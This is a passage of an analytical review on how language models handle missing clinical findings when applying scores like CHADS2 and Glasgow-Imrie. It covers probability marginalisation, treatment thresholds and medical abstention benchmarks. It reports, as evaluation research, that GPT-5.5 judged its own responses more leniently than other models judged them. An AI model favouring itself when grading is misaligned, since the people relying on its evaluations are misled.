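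Part of the improvement may have little to do with missing values. With the gaps marked, the models' estimates differed from the observed death rates by 26 to 54 percentage points on average. Errors that large suggest the estimates were mostly far too high, since most patients in such a unit survive. If so, almost any instruction that lowered them would have reduced the log-loss.

The researchers found that the language models' estimates tended to improve for the same patients as the logistic regression's estimates did when it was given data on which values were missing. This is some evidence that the models used the fact that values were missing, but the same pattern could arise if both methods simply lowered their risk estimates for survivors. Testing an instruction that lowers the estimates without mentioning missing values would help to separate the two explanations.

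The researchers also gave the models up to 50 example patients with known outcomes. With these examples and the statement about stability, the smallest model reached a log-loss of 0.391, the lowest of any combination. The same examples worsened the 14-billion-parameter model's log-loss from 0.426 to 0.515. Examples from the same unit therefore don't reliably teach a model what gaps in that unit's records mean.

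The successful instruction also depended on the researchers already knowing what a gap usually meant in this unit. In a hospital where results are missing because the laboratory closes at night, the same instruction could lead a model to underestimate the risk. The experiment tested predictions of death, so it doesn't show whether the instruction would make premature verdicts on clinical scores more or less common.

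### When the assumption is defensible

Assuming a normal value is easiest to defend under three conditions:

- Someone knows why the value is missing, and the reason makes a normal value likely.
- Whoever reports the result states the assumption.
- Researchers have validated the tool with the same assumption, in a setting where values are missing about as often and for similar reasons.

Validation can make the estimated risk correct even when some totals are wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients have a total of 3 when missing values count as normal, but 100 of them would have a total of 5 if someone had measured everything. The death rate among the 1,000 already includes the deaths of those 100. A doctor who uses the same convention in a similar unit can apply that rate to a new patient with a total of 3, even if the patient's true total is higher. If a laboratory closes and more results go missing,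 the rate may no longer apply.

This defence applies to the risk estimate, but it doesn't establish the patient's actual findings. Even a validated convention can't show whether the patient's true total reaches 5.

Researchers often don't state what they assumed about missing values. The systematic review *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries* found that only 34.1% of APACHE II assessments and 31.0% of SAPS II assessments mentioned missing values. Ranzani and colleagues, by contrast, state that they counted organ systems with missing data as 0, and they repeated their analyses using only patients with complete data.

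A model that answers a member of the public is in a much weaker position than a doctor using SOFA-2 in a unit like the Swedish ones:

| Condition | SOFA-2 in the Swedish units | Model answering a user |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the gap favours a normal value | often plausible, because doctors choose which tests to order | usually unknown |
| The assumption is explicit | yes, in the published methods | only if the answer states it |
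| Researchers have validated the tool with the assumption | yes, for predicting death | no known validation |

Suppose a woman of 68 tells a model that she has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, and asks whether she is high-risk according to CHADS2. She doesn't mention heart failure, diabetes or an earlier stroke. Her total could be from 1 to 5, and the threshold for high risk is 2. She would probably remember a major stroke and might well have mentioned it, so her silence is some evidence that she hasn't had one. But she may not know that a few minutes of slurred speech years ago could have been a transient ischaemic attack, or that diabetes counts towards the score. No doctor has examined her and decided these questions were unnecessary.

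Kobayashi and colleagues describe a similar problem when a patient gives a model only some of their blood test results. Which results are missing then depends on the patient's behaviour and medical knowledge rather than a doctor's decision. If the patient copied only the results that the laboratory marked as abnormal, the missing ones are probably normal, but if they copied only the results they understood, the missing ones could be normal or abnormal.

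The model could still give the woman a useful answer by telling her that her total is 1, below the threshold, if she has never had heart failure, diabetes, a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack, and that any one of these would make her high-risk. She could then check this assumption herself. If the model tells her only that she is "not high-risk", she has no reason to mention the slurred speech.

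## What would calibrated reasoning do with the same missing findings?

If a model gives the woman with atrial fibrillation a total of 1 on the stated assumption that she has none of the other conditions, she can check that assumption, but she doesn't know how likely it is to be true. Calibrated reasoning would also give her that probability. When a calibrated model gives patients a 30% chance of being high-risk, about 30% of them are high-risk.

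Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. If 30% of a clinic's patients were high-risk, a model that answered "30%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor tell which patients those were. A good model also needs to assign higher risks to the patients who turn out to have the outcome, an ability that Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) call discrimination in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*.

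### Adding up the possibilities

Where imputation settles on one value for each missing finding, a calibrated reasoner considers every combination of values the findings could take, estimates how probable each combination is given the recorded findings, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that reach the threshold T:

P(S ≥ T, given what is known) = the sum of P(combination, given what is known) over all combinations with S ≥ T

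Statisticians call this marginalisation. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the general form, which multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of the outcome given that combination, then adds the products. For a clinical score, the outcome is that the total reaches T. Each combination either reaches T or doesn't, so the outcome's probability given that combination is 1 or 0, and the general form reduces to the sum above.

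The 65-year-old man's record mentions none of the other four CHADS2 conditions. For illustration, we can use round numbers for the probability that he has each one: 0.2 for heart failure, 0.6 for hypertension, 0.2 for diabetes and 0.1 for an earlier stroke. We also assume that the conditions are independent.

| Total | How he could reach it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the four conditions | 23.0% |
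| 1 | one of heart failure, hypertension and diabetes | 46.1% |
| 2 | two of those three, or only a stroke | 21.3% |
| 3 | all three, or a stroke and one of them | 7.3% |
| 4 | a stroke and two of them | 2.1% |
| 5 | all four conditions | 0.2% |

The last four rows add up to about 31%, which is his chance of being high-risk. A model that assumes all four conditions are absent puts that chance at 0. That assumption has only a 23% chance of being true. The verdict "not met" is more likely to be correct, at 69%, because he can have one of the 1-point conditions and still score below 2.

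The man is more likely than not to have hypertension. A model that filled in the likeliest value for every item would therefore give him hypertension and nothing else, for a total of 1, and would still answer "not met". If it used average values instead, with 0.6 points for hypertension, his total would be 1.2, which is also below 2. The 31% is spread over many combinations of findings, and a model loses all of it when it reduces them to a single total.

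### Where the probabilities come from

Published figures can replace the round numbers. *Predicting common cardiovascular and non-cardiovascular outcomes after new-onset atrial fibrillation* covers 198,995 British patients. Of these, 14.0% had heart failure, 57.4% had hypertension, 14.0% had diabetes, and 9.5% had already had a stroke or a clot that blocked an artery elsewhere. With these figures, the man's chance of reaching 2 points is about 24%.

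The average patient in that study was almost 76, so the figures may not fit a man of 65. *Polygenic risk-based prediction of heart failure in young patients with atrial fibrillation* gives figures by age for 21,167 people in UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers. This study was designed to predict heart failure, so the last two rows of the table use the 14.0% from the larger study. That figure is probably too high for people under 60.

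| Probabilities used | Heart failure | Hypertension | Diabetes | Earlier stroke | Chance of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 31% |
| British patients of all ages | 14.0% | 57.4% | 14.0% | 9.5% | 24% |
| UK Biobank, 60 and over | 14.0% | 65.1% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| UK Biobank, under 60 | 14.0% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 5.1% | 16% |

In the under-60 group, each condition is more likely to be absent than present, but the chance of reaching 2 points is still about one in six.

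All four results assume that the conditions are independent, but people with one of them often have another. With the round numbers, the chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how the conditions overlap. It would be 10% if nobody had more than one of heart failure, hypertension and diabetes, because only the patients with a stroke would reach 2 points. It would be 50% if everyone with heart failure or diabetes also had hypertension, nobody had all three, and the strokes occurred in other patients. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show that a reliable estimate needs data on how often the conditions occur together, as well as the separate percentages.

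The published percentages also describe all patients with atrial fibrillation, not just those whose records, like this man's, don't mention the conditions. The absence of a value can be informative, so Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model could estimate, one based only on the recorded values and one that also accounts for which values are missing. In their example of a patient with a head injury, someone with a serious brain injury may be unable to say whether they take an anticoagulant, so a missing answer makes a brain injury more likely.

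For the man with atrial fibrillation, by contrast, the gaps probably make the unrecorded risk factors less likely, since a doctor is more likely to write down a stroke than its absence. If the gaps halved each of the four round-number probabilities, his chance of reaching 2 points would fall from 31% to 11%.

In Catoire and colleagues' simulations, the best possible prediction had smaller errors when it used the pattern of missing values, provided that the pattern carried information about the outcome. But they warn that this advantage can disappear when values go missing for different reasons where a model is used than in its training data. A language model usually has no information about why a pasted note has gaps, so it would be safer to ignore the pattern or give one probability for each plausible explanation.

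### The pancreatitis patient

Gemini 3 Pro gave the verdict "not met" for the man with pancreatitis. He has severe disease by the Glasgow-Imrie score if at least three of his four missing blood tests are abnormal. The table shows the chance of this under four assumptions.

| Chance that each result is abnormal | Relation between the results | Chance that at least three are abnormal |
|---|---|---|
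| 20% | independent | 2.7% |
| 50% for urea, 20% for the others | independent | 5.6% |
| 50% | independent | 31% |
| 20% | all abnormal or all normal | 20% |

In the first and last rows, each test has the same chance of being abnormal, but the chance of severe disease is seven times as high in the last. Real results will fall between these extremes. The four tests are in the score because they tend to become abnormal when pancreatitis is severe, so one abnormal result makes the others more likely. Calcium and albumin are also linked directly, because albumin carries much of the calcium in the blood.

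The second row allows for the man's signs of fluid loss. A calibrated reasoner would have to weigh these against his four normal findings, and the model's verdict of "not met" could be right about 97% of the time or only about 70%.

### Filling in one value in practice

Statisticians do sometimes fill in a single value for a missing finding when they use a prediction model on a new patient. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a hospital whose electronic record calculated the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The patient was already under anaesthetic by then, so the doctor could no longer ask about missing items. According to the paper, estimating a missing value from the patient's other data is better than dropping the item or inserting the overall average. *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024) also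 recommends this method, because it is easy to build into an online risk calculator.

This differs from normal-value imputation because the filled-in value depends on the patient and the result is a risk instead of a verdict. It may still be less accurate than marginalisation, which averages over the possible values of the missing finding. In simulations in *Logistic Regression with Missing Covariates* (2018), marginalisation predicted better on average than three imputation methods, both on a measure of discrimination and on two scores for the accuracy of the stated probabilities.

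Tsvetanova and colleagues tested what happens when researchers handle missing data one way while building a prediction model and doctors handle it another way while using the model. They simulated 600 scenarios in which one of two inputs was sometimes missing. One method filled in the average for a measurement and the most common category for a yes-or-no finding, which they note is sometimes called the "risk factor absent" approach. Models used with this method lost calibration unless researchers had also built them with it. The name doesn't fit hypertension in older people with atrial fibrillation, because most of them have hypertension and the method would fill in "present".

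Catoire and colleagues cite a result showing that a sufficiently flexible model can learn to make the best possible predictions even if every gap in its training data is filled with a zero, because it learns what a zero in that position usually means. This doesn't justify crude imputation for CHADS2, which has fixed points and can't learn that a 0 for diabetes sometimes means that nobody asked.

### From a probability to a decision

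A 31% chance of being high-risk may be enough to justify treatment. Suppose that treating a patient who has a disease brings a benefit B, that treating one who doesn't have it does a harm H, and that p is the probability of disease. Treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this formula to a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 25%, so a 31% chance is enough to act on, but the 24% from the British data falls just short. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and either estimate is enough to act on.

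The formula assumes that a patient either has the disease and benefits from treatment or doesn't have it and can only be harmed. A CHADS2 total doesn't divide patients this way, because even a man with a total of 1 can have a stroke, and an anticoagulant lowers his risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how misleading the formula can be when the "disease" is the event that the treatment is meant to prevent. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81%. The researchers put the harm from major bleeding at 4.8%. With another clot as the disease, the formula gives a threshold of 83%, which no doctor would follow.

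They recommend comparing the risk of the event itself with the harm divided by the relative reduction, which gives a threshold of 5.9%. The threshold falls to 4.4% if patients think a major bleed is three quarters as bad as a clot, the typical view in the cited surveys.

The same approach works for the man with atrial fibrillation. Weighting Gage and colleagues' stroke rate for each total by that total's probability in the first table gives an average of about 3.2 strokes per 100 patient-years. Assuming that every missing condition is absent gives a total of 0 and a rate of 1.9. Suppose, for illustration, that an anticoagulant prevents 60% of strokes and that its bleeding does as much harm as 1.5 strokes per 100 patient-years. The benefit then outweighs the harm only if his stroke rate without treatment is above 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5. A doctor who uses the average would therefore recommend the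 tablets, but one who assumes that the missing conditions are absent would not.

### When another question is worth asking

In practice, the doctor would ask him about the missing conditions before prescribing anything. Pauker and Kassirer analyzed the choice of whether to test before treating in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the benefits and risks of the treatment and the reliability and risks of the test. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the expected benefit of a better treatment decision outweighs the test's risks.

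The table applies this idea to the man's missing findings, using the round numbers. It shows his chance of reaching 2 points after a reliable answer to one question.

| Question | Chance if the answer is yes | Chance if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke? | 100% | 23% |
| Heart failure? | 71% | 21% |
| Diabetes? | 71% | 21% |
| Hypertension? | 42% | 14% |

An answer can change the decision only if the doctor's threshold for acting lies between the two percentages in its row. For simplicity, this assumes that treatment starts to help at a total of 2. At a threshold of 50%, the answer about hypertension cannot change the decision by itself, because the patient's percentage stays below 50% either way.

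At a threshold of 25%, any of the four answers could change the decision, and hypertension is the best single question even though it counts for only half as many points as a stroke. Without asking, the doctor would treat all 100 such patients. If the doctor asks about hypertension and doesn't treat the 40 who lack it, about 35 avoid an unnecessary treatment and about 5 miss one they needed. A missed treatment counts three times as much as an unnecessary one, so the net gain equals about 18 unnecessary treatments avoided. Asking about a stroke gains only about 6, because nine in ten patients say no and their chance then falls barely below the threshold.

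How large the gain must be depends on the delay and risk involved in getting the answer. Asking a patient who is in the room takes seconds, so almost any gain is enough. A blood test that delays treatment, or a scan that carries risks, needs a larger gain.

Judging questions one at a time can undervalue those that matter only together. With a treatment threshold of 10%, no single answer in the table would change the decision to treat. But if the man has neither hypertension nor an earlier stroke, his chance falls to 4%, and he shouldn't be treated.

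Vera Zúñiga's program avoids this mistake without using probabilities. It counts a missing finding as relevant if the answer would change the category for at least one combination of the other missing findings. With the ideal clinician, it was as accurate as a version that asked about everything missing, but it asked 0.92 questions per patient instead of 1.78. Another version, which first asked the questions most likely to affect the decision, asked 0.90. That version also used some of its questions to confirm doubtful readings of the note, so the effect of ordering alone is unclear.

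### Is the range test too strict?

Watanabe and colleagues require a model to consider "all hypotheses about missing information, including unlikely ones". This is arguably stricter than good medicine. If each of the missing tests in the pancreatitis case has a 20% chance of being abnormal and the tests are independent, the answer "not met" has a 97% chance of being right, and doctors often have to act on less certainty than that. ClinDet-Bench marks the answer wrong, just as it would if the chance were 50%.

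The range test also gives full weight to a remote possibility about a missing finding but none to the possibility that a recorded finding is wrong. An entry such as "no history of stroke" may be mistaken, and a consistent reasoner would allow for that too.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify the models' answers. In the pancreatitis case, a calibrated reasoner would put the chance of severe disease at about 3% instead of answering "not met", and the doctor could compare that figure with a threshold for acting. If missing a severe case were 50 times as bad as monitoring a mild one too closely, the threshold would be about 2%, and closer monitoring would be justified. A doctor who hears only "not met" can't make this comparison. Of the three answers ClinDet-Bench allows, the record supports only "unable to determine".

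The range test also needs no probabilities. Anyone who knows the score's points can check whether a case is determinable and will get the same answer. But the probability in the pancreatitis case ranged from 2.7% to 31% depending on the assumptions, and a language model isn't a safe source for those assumptions, because the models in Kobayashi and colleagues' study were far off when they estimated the risk of death.

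The two approaches always give the same verdict in a determinable case. If every possible total reaches the threshold, the sum of the probabilities is 1, and if none does, it is 0, whatever the individual probabilities are. A model could therefore check the range first and estimate a probability only when the range leaves the verdict open. It could also try several plausible sets of probabilities. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the published figures gave 16% to 26%, so a doctor who acts at a probability of 10% would act on any of them, while one who acts at 20% would need to know more.

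Benchmark designers could reward this kind of answer by asking for a probability instead of a verdict. They would need to know the correct probability for each case, which they could calculate in a simulation such as Vera Zúñiga's.

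## Do models notice missing information in other medical tasks?

Anyone can use the points in a clinical score to work out whether missing findings matter. Most diagnoses have no such rule, so researchers who study other medical tasks rely on someone to judge whether a question has become unanswerable. Most of these studies found that models often answer medical questions even when an important fact is missing. But most record only the final answer, so they show that a model answered too early but not whether it assumed a value for the missing fact.

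### Exam questions with the key fact removed

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test made from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half come from MedQA, a public set based on medical licensing exams, and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank. For each question, GPT-4.1-mini picked the fact a reader would most need to answer it, then rewrote the question without that fact. The researchers tested models on the complete and cut versions, each with and without an added option to abstain.

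The tests included open models with up to 32 billion parameters and four GPT models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows some of the MedQA results for models that answered directly, without solved examples. "Correct" means the model chose the original answer when it had no option to abstain.

| Model | Abstained, complete | Abstained, fact removed | Correct, complete | Correct, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
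| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 4% | 71% | 56% |
| MedGemma 4B | 1% | 1% | 53% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 3% | 69% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 13% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13% | 21% | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 49% | 54% | 43% |

Removing the key fact raised abstention by at most 11 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B abstained most often, but it also abstained on 38% of the complete questions, so a high abstention rate doesn't mean a model has detected missing information. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible, since a model can lack the medical knowledge to answer a complete question.

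The published abstention rate for the GPT models is 0 in every setting, including those with no option to abstain. The open models have no published rate in those settings, so the GPT zeros may be placeholders and are weak evidence that the GPT models never abstained.

Annotators checked 49 of the cut questions and judged that a doctor would abstain on 38 of them. In the output compared with these judgements, Qwen abstained on 5 of the 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the model could tell the two kinds of question apart. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model "rarely abstains unnecessarily", because 5 of its 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate. However, if it had abstained at random, about 78% of its abstentions would be expected to be appropriate, because 38 of the 49 questions called for abstention.

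Few of the cut questions are still answerable, so a model that always abstained would do well on them. The complete versions are therefore needed to detect unnecessary abstention. Apart from those few answerable cut questions, MedAbstain has no equivalent of ClinDet-Bench's incomplete but determinable cases.

Models that couldn't abstain still chose the original answer to about half of the cut questions, although blind guessing among five options would be right only 20% of the time. The remaining facts probably often pointed to the answer, or the models may have memorized some of the public questions. The prompt also encouraged guessing by stating that one option was correct and asking for the model's "best effort".

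Adding four solved examples to the prompt had mixed effects. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on the cut MedQA questions rose from 13% to 29%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 49% to 22%, even though the pool of examples for cut questions included some where abstaining was the right answer. The few-shot prompt in ClinDet-Bench worked much better, perhaps because it also explained how to check whether the missing findings mattered.

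Machcha and colleagues also report that models abstain slightly less when they reason before answering, which would agree with AbstentionBench. Their figures don't support this, because several of the "thinking" results match the average of that model's results with and without solved examples. On the cut questions, Qwen3-8B's rate is 13.19% without examples and 28.94% with them, and its rate with thinking is 21.06%, the average of the two. The comparison probably measures the effect of the examples.

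These results don't show why a model answered. The researchers scored only the chosen option, so a model that assumed a normal blood test would look the same as one that recognised the disease from the symptoms.

### Questions with nothing about the patient

Missing information should be easier to notice when everything about the patient is missing. *LongHealth*, an older benchmark described in *Medmarks* (2026), tests this case with 20 fictional patients, each with more than 5,000 words of documents. In its third task, the model gets a question about a patient but none of that patient's documents, so it should decline to answer. The models first tested on LongHealth are now outdated, so their results are a poor guide to current systems.

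In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. He removed the patient description from 100 MedQA questions, leaving only the final question and the options, and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Grok 4.3 chose another option in 10% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15%, GPT-5.5 in 17% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 20%. With 300 questions, the range was 9% to 22%.

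These models abstained far more often than those in MedAbstain, but they were also newer, could reason before answering, and their prompt included a note that one of the options might indicate missing information. Afrasyab therefore regards the results as close to a best case.

Some questions may also have been answerable without the patient's details. This happened with MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where the models still answered in 86% to 92% of cases. Afrasyab attributes this to the questions being short and often still containing all the necessary information.

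### Messages that stop halfway

Afrasyab's main experiment used 50 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench collection. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in each and checked whether the model acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. A confident, definite answer counted as a failure.

In one case, a user's question about taking one line of cocaine broke off mid-word. Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed this out, openly guessed the rest and confidently answered its guess. This resembles Gemini 3 Pro's answer in the pancreatitis case, although here the missing information was part of the question rather than a clinical finding. Afrasyab notes that a doctor might accept the cocaine answer because it combined a warning with practical advice.

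In another message, a woman who had given birth six weeks earlier asked GPT-5.5 for a three-month plan for mild depression. The shortened message didn't mention whether she was breastfeeding or taking medication, and the model wrote the plan without pointing out that this information was missing. The response doesn't show whether the model assumed she was doing neither or didn't consider the questions.

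Language models from the same four companies judged the responses. The measured failure rate depended on which of them did the judging:

| Model | Failures according to GPT-5.5 | Failures according to the other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and third when the other companies' models judged it. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the responses. One found 48% of them too confident and the other 30%, while the four judging models' figures ranged from 16% to 34%. The clinicians agreed on only 37 of the 50. Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians' approaches may be defensible, because one doctor may want a model to ask before it advises, while another may accept advice that states its conditions.

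Afrasyab reviewed 33 of the shortened messages and found that 24 stopped in the middle of a word, 14 were still answerable and 7 involved tasks such as rewriting a text. On the messages he judged clinical and truly incomplete, the failure rates were 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for both GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and 32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A response counted as a failure unless most of the judges approved it. He points out that a fluent question missing one important fact is more realistic than a broken sentence, and harder to recognise as incomplete.

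Afrasyab is the study's only author, funded it through his own company and was one of its three human raters. The two independent clinicians' ratings do not depend on his, but someone outside the study still needs to check which messages he selected as truly incomplete.

### The first stage of a diagnosis

Doctors normally start with incomplete information, so they draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. Rao and colleagues tested this step in an April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, first age, sex and symptoms, then the physical examination and laboratory results.

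Mass General Brigham summarises its researchers' results in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. But every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The researchers gave the models the next set of findings even after such a failure, so a model could still reach the correct diagnosis.

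Missing information may explain only part of this contrast. Listing all the plausible diseases may be harder than naming one, even with a complete record. To separate the effect of missing information from the difficulty of the task, researchers could ask for a differential diagnosis at every stage and see whether it improves as the model receives more findings.

The failure rate also seems to come from strict marking. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the study's overall score is the area of a polygon that represents accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning. If this is the ordinary area of a chart with five equally spaced axes, the score as a share of the maximum is

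(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) ÷ 5

where each r is the accuracy in one area. A model with 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis could reach at most 68%, even if it were perfect at everything else. Yet GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78%. The likely explanation is that a partly correct list earned some credit towards the score but still counted as a failure.

A list that omits a plausible disease may mean that the model settled on an explanation too early, but it could also reflect a gap in the model's medical knowledge. The omission doesn't show that the model treated an unmentioned symptom as absent. The results are also not very recent. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the tests date from 2025, and medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

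### When the model can ask

In a conversation, a model that notices a gap can ask about it instead of abstaining. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA questions into simulated consultations in which the model had to collect the findings itself. Its diagnostic accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its accuracy on the original questions.

*MediQ* (2024) also gives the model only part of the case at first and lets it request more. GPT-4 and Llama 3 had difficulty gathering the information they needed. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that instructing the models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. A purpose-built system that estimated its own confidence more accurately did substantially better. CRAFT-MD, another benchmark, also tests how models take a history over several turns.

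These results come from old models. When a model gives a wrong diagnosis after a conversation, it may have stopped asking questions too early, asked about the wrong things or misused the answers. Only the first resembles a premature verdict. An open consultation is also harder than the task in Vera Zúñiga's study, because the model has no list of inputs and has to work out which facts are missing.

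More recent benchmarks give models a wider choice of actions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* lets a model answer, ask for hidden facts about the patient's case, or defer the decision. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) covers primary care, where the model has to choose whether to ask questions, examine, test, treat or refer the patient, within limits on cost and risk. With these options, researchers can tell whether a model that notices missing information asks for it or leaves the decision to someone else.

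*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) notes that the patients in AgentClinic are wholly or partly simulated. It also describes two benchmarks built from real hospital cases. In MIMIC-CDM, the model must request examinations and tests before it makes a diagnosis, while ClinEnv divides hospital admissions into a series of decisions. Real cases make the findings more realistic, but a model can obtain only what the hospital recorded. A patient at home may not know an answer, or may leave out a symptom that seems unimportant, so a model that asks all the right questions may still have to decide with findings missing.

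### Does stated confidence fall when information is missing?

When a model answers before it has enough information, low stated confidence could still alert the user. Cross-sectional studies of confidence in clinical answers usually compare confidence with correctness rather than test whether it falls when information is removed.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions and asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. On the original questions, GPT-5's mean confidence was 0.81, close to its accuracy of 83%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

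| Model | Mean confidence, original questions | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.87 | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 24% |

GPT-5 chose the new option only half as often as GPT-4o, so a user who saw only the answers would have preferred GPT-4o. But GPT-5's confidence would have given users more warning of wrong answers, because about 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's.

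This experiment removed an answer option rather than a finding about the patient, so the question still contained all its facts and "insufficient information" was not strictly true. A model that had worked out the right answer might have rejected it for this reason. Afrasyab used the more accurate wording "None of the other answers is correct". On 200 MedMCQA questions, the four newer models he tested wrongly chose another option 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 62% to 81% for the three GPT models here. Either the wording or the newer models could explain the difference.

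Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, the strongest being that the information might not be enough to be certain of the diagnosis. Mean confidence fell by 0.04 at most. They see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the models had little reason to become less confident, because the questions were still complete and accuracy barely changed.

MedAbstain comes closer to the question because it removes a clinical fact, although it measures uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options instead of the model's stated confidence. For each question, MedAbstain keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off on a separate part of the data so that the kept options will include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. In this method, called conformal prediction, a larger set of kept options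 indicates more uncertainty.

When the key fact was missing and the models couldn't abstain, the average set grew from 2.1 to 2.7 options for Phi-4 and from 1.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1. This suggests greater uncertainty but doesn't prove that the models became less confident. The sets would also grow if a model kept the same confidence but made more mistakes, because the cut-off would have to be lower to include the correct answer 90% of the time.

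Machcha and colleagues' main finding, that offering an option to abstain increases uncertainty more than removing a fact does, has a similar problem, because the extra option can enlarge the set by itself. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its set contained all five options before the abstain option was added and all six afterwards.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses a more direct question, asking a model to estimate, without answering the task, the probability that it could answer correctly from the information available so far. Clinical scores would suit this method well, because a model that can apply the score correctly should give a probability close to 1 in every determinable case and a lower one in undeterminable cases.

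## What stops a model from assuming the missing findings?

The simplest remedies change only the prompt, and the most thorough uses ordinary code instead of the model to reach the verdict. Watanabe and colleagues tried a warning, a self-check and worked cases on the eight models in ClinDet-Bench. The table compares the warning and the worked cases with the step-by-step prompt alone. Its bottom row is calculated from the published accuracies and the number of cases per model.

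| Model | Undeterminable, step by step | Undeterminable, with warning | Undeterminable, with worked cases | Determinable, step by step | Determinable, with warning | Determinable, with worked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| o3-pro | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
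| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

"Determinable" here means incomplete but determinable.

### A warning in the prompt

The cautionary prompt extends the step-by-step prompt with a warning that a wrong answer can do extreme harm and a claim that the user will be imprisoned and fined for mistakes. It then tells the model to "only answer the questions that you are super confident of" and otherwise to choose "Unable to determine".

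The warning had a small effect. Across all models, correct answers on undeterminable cases rose from 236 to 247 out of 452, and correct answers on incomplete but determinable cases fell by three. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o gave more premature verdicts with the warning than without it. In the preprint by Watanabe and colleagues, accuracy on undeterminable cases had risen more, from 55% to 64%. When the researchers doubled the number of cases, the gain shrank to about two percentage points.

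Such a warning can help only a model that doubts its answer. If a model has already counted an unmentioned stroke as absent, its total looks complete and it has no obvious reason to abstain. The warning also gives no guidance on which gaps matter. Among the errors the physician could classify, models treated the gap itself as decisive in 32% with the warning and 17% without it. This suggests the warning made models react more to gaps without making them better at judging whether a gap could change the verdict. However, the classification covers fewer than half of the errors made with the warning.

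These results do not clearly support the claim that fewer premature verdicts "inevitably" mean more unnecessary abstention. Only o3-pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 showed the expected trade-off, becoming more accurate on undeterminable cases and less accurate on determinable ones when given the warning. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on both kinds of case, and GPT-5.2 did worse on both. Most of these changes amount to a few answers, so they could be due to chance.

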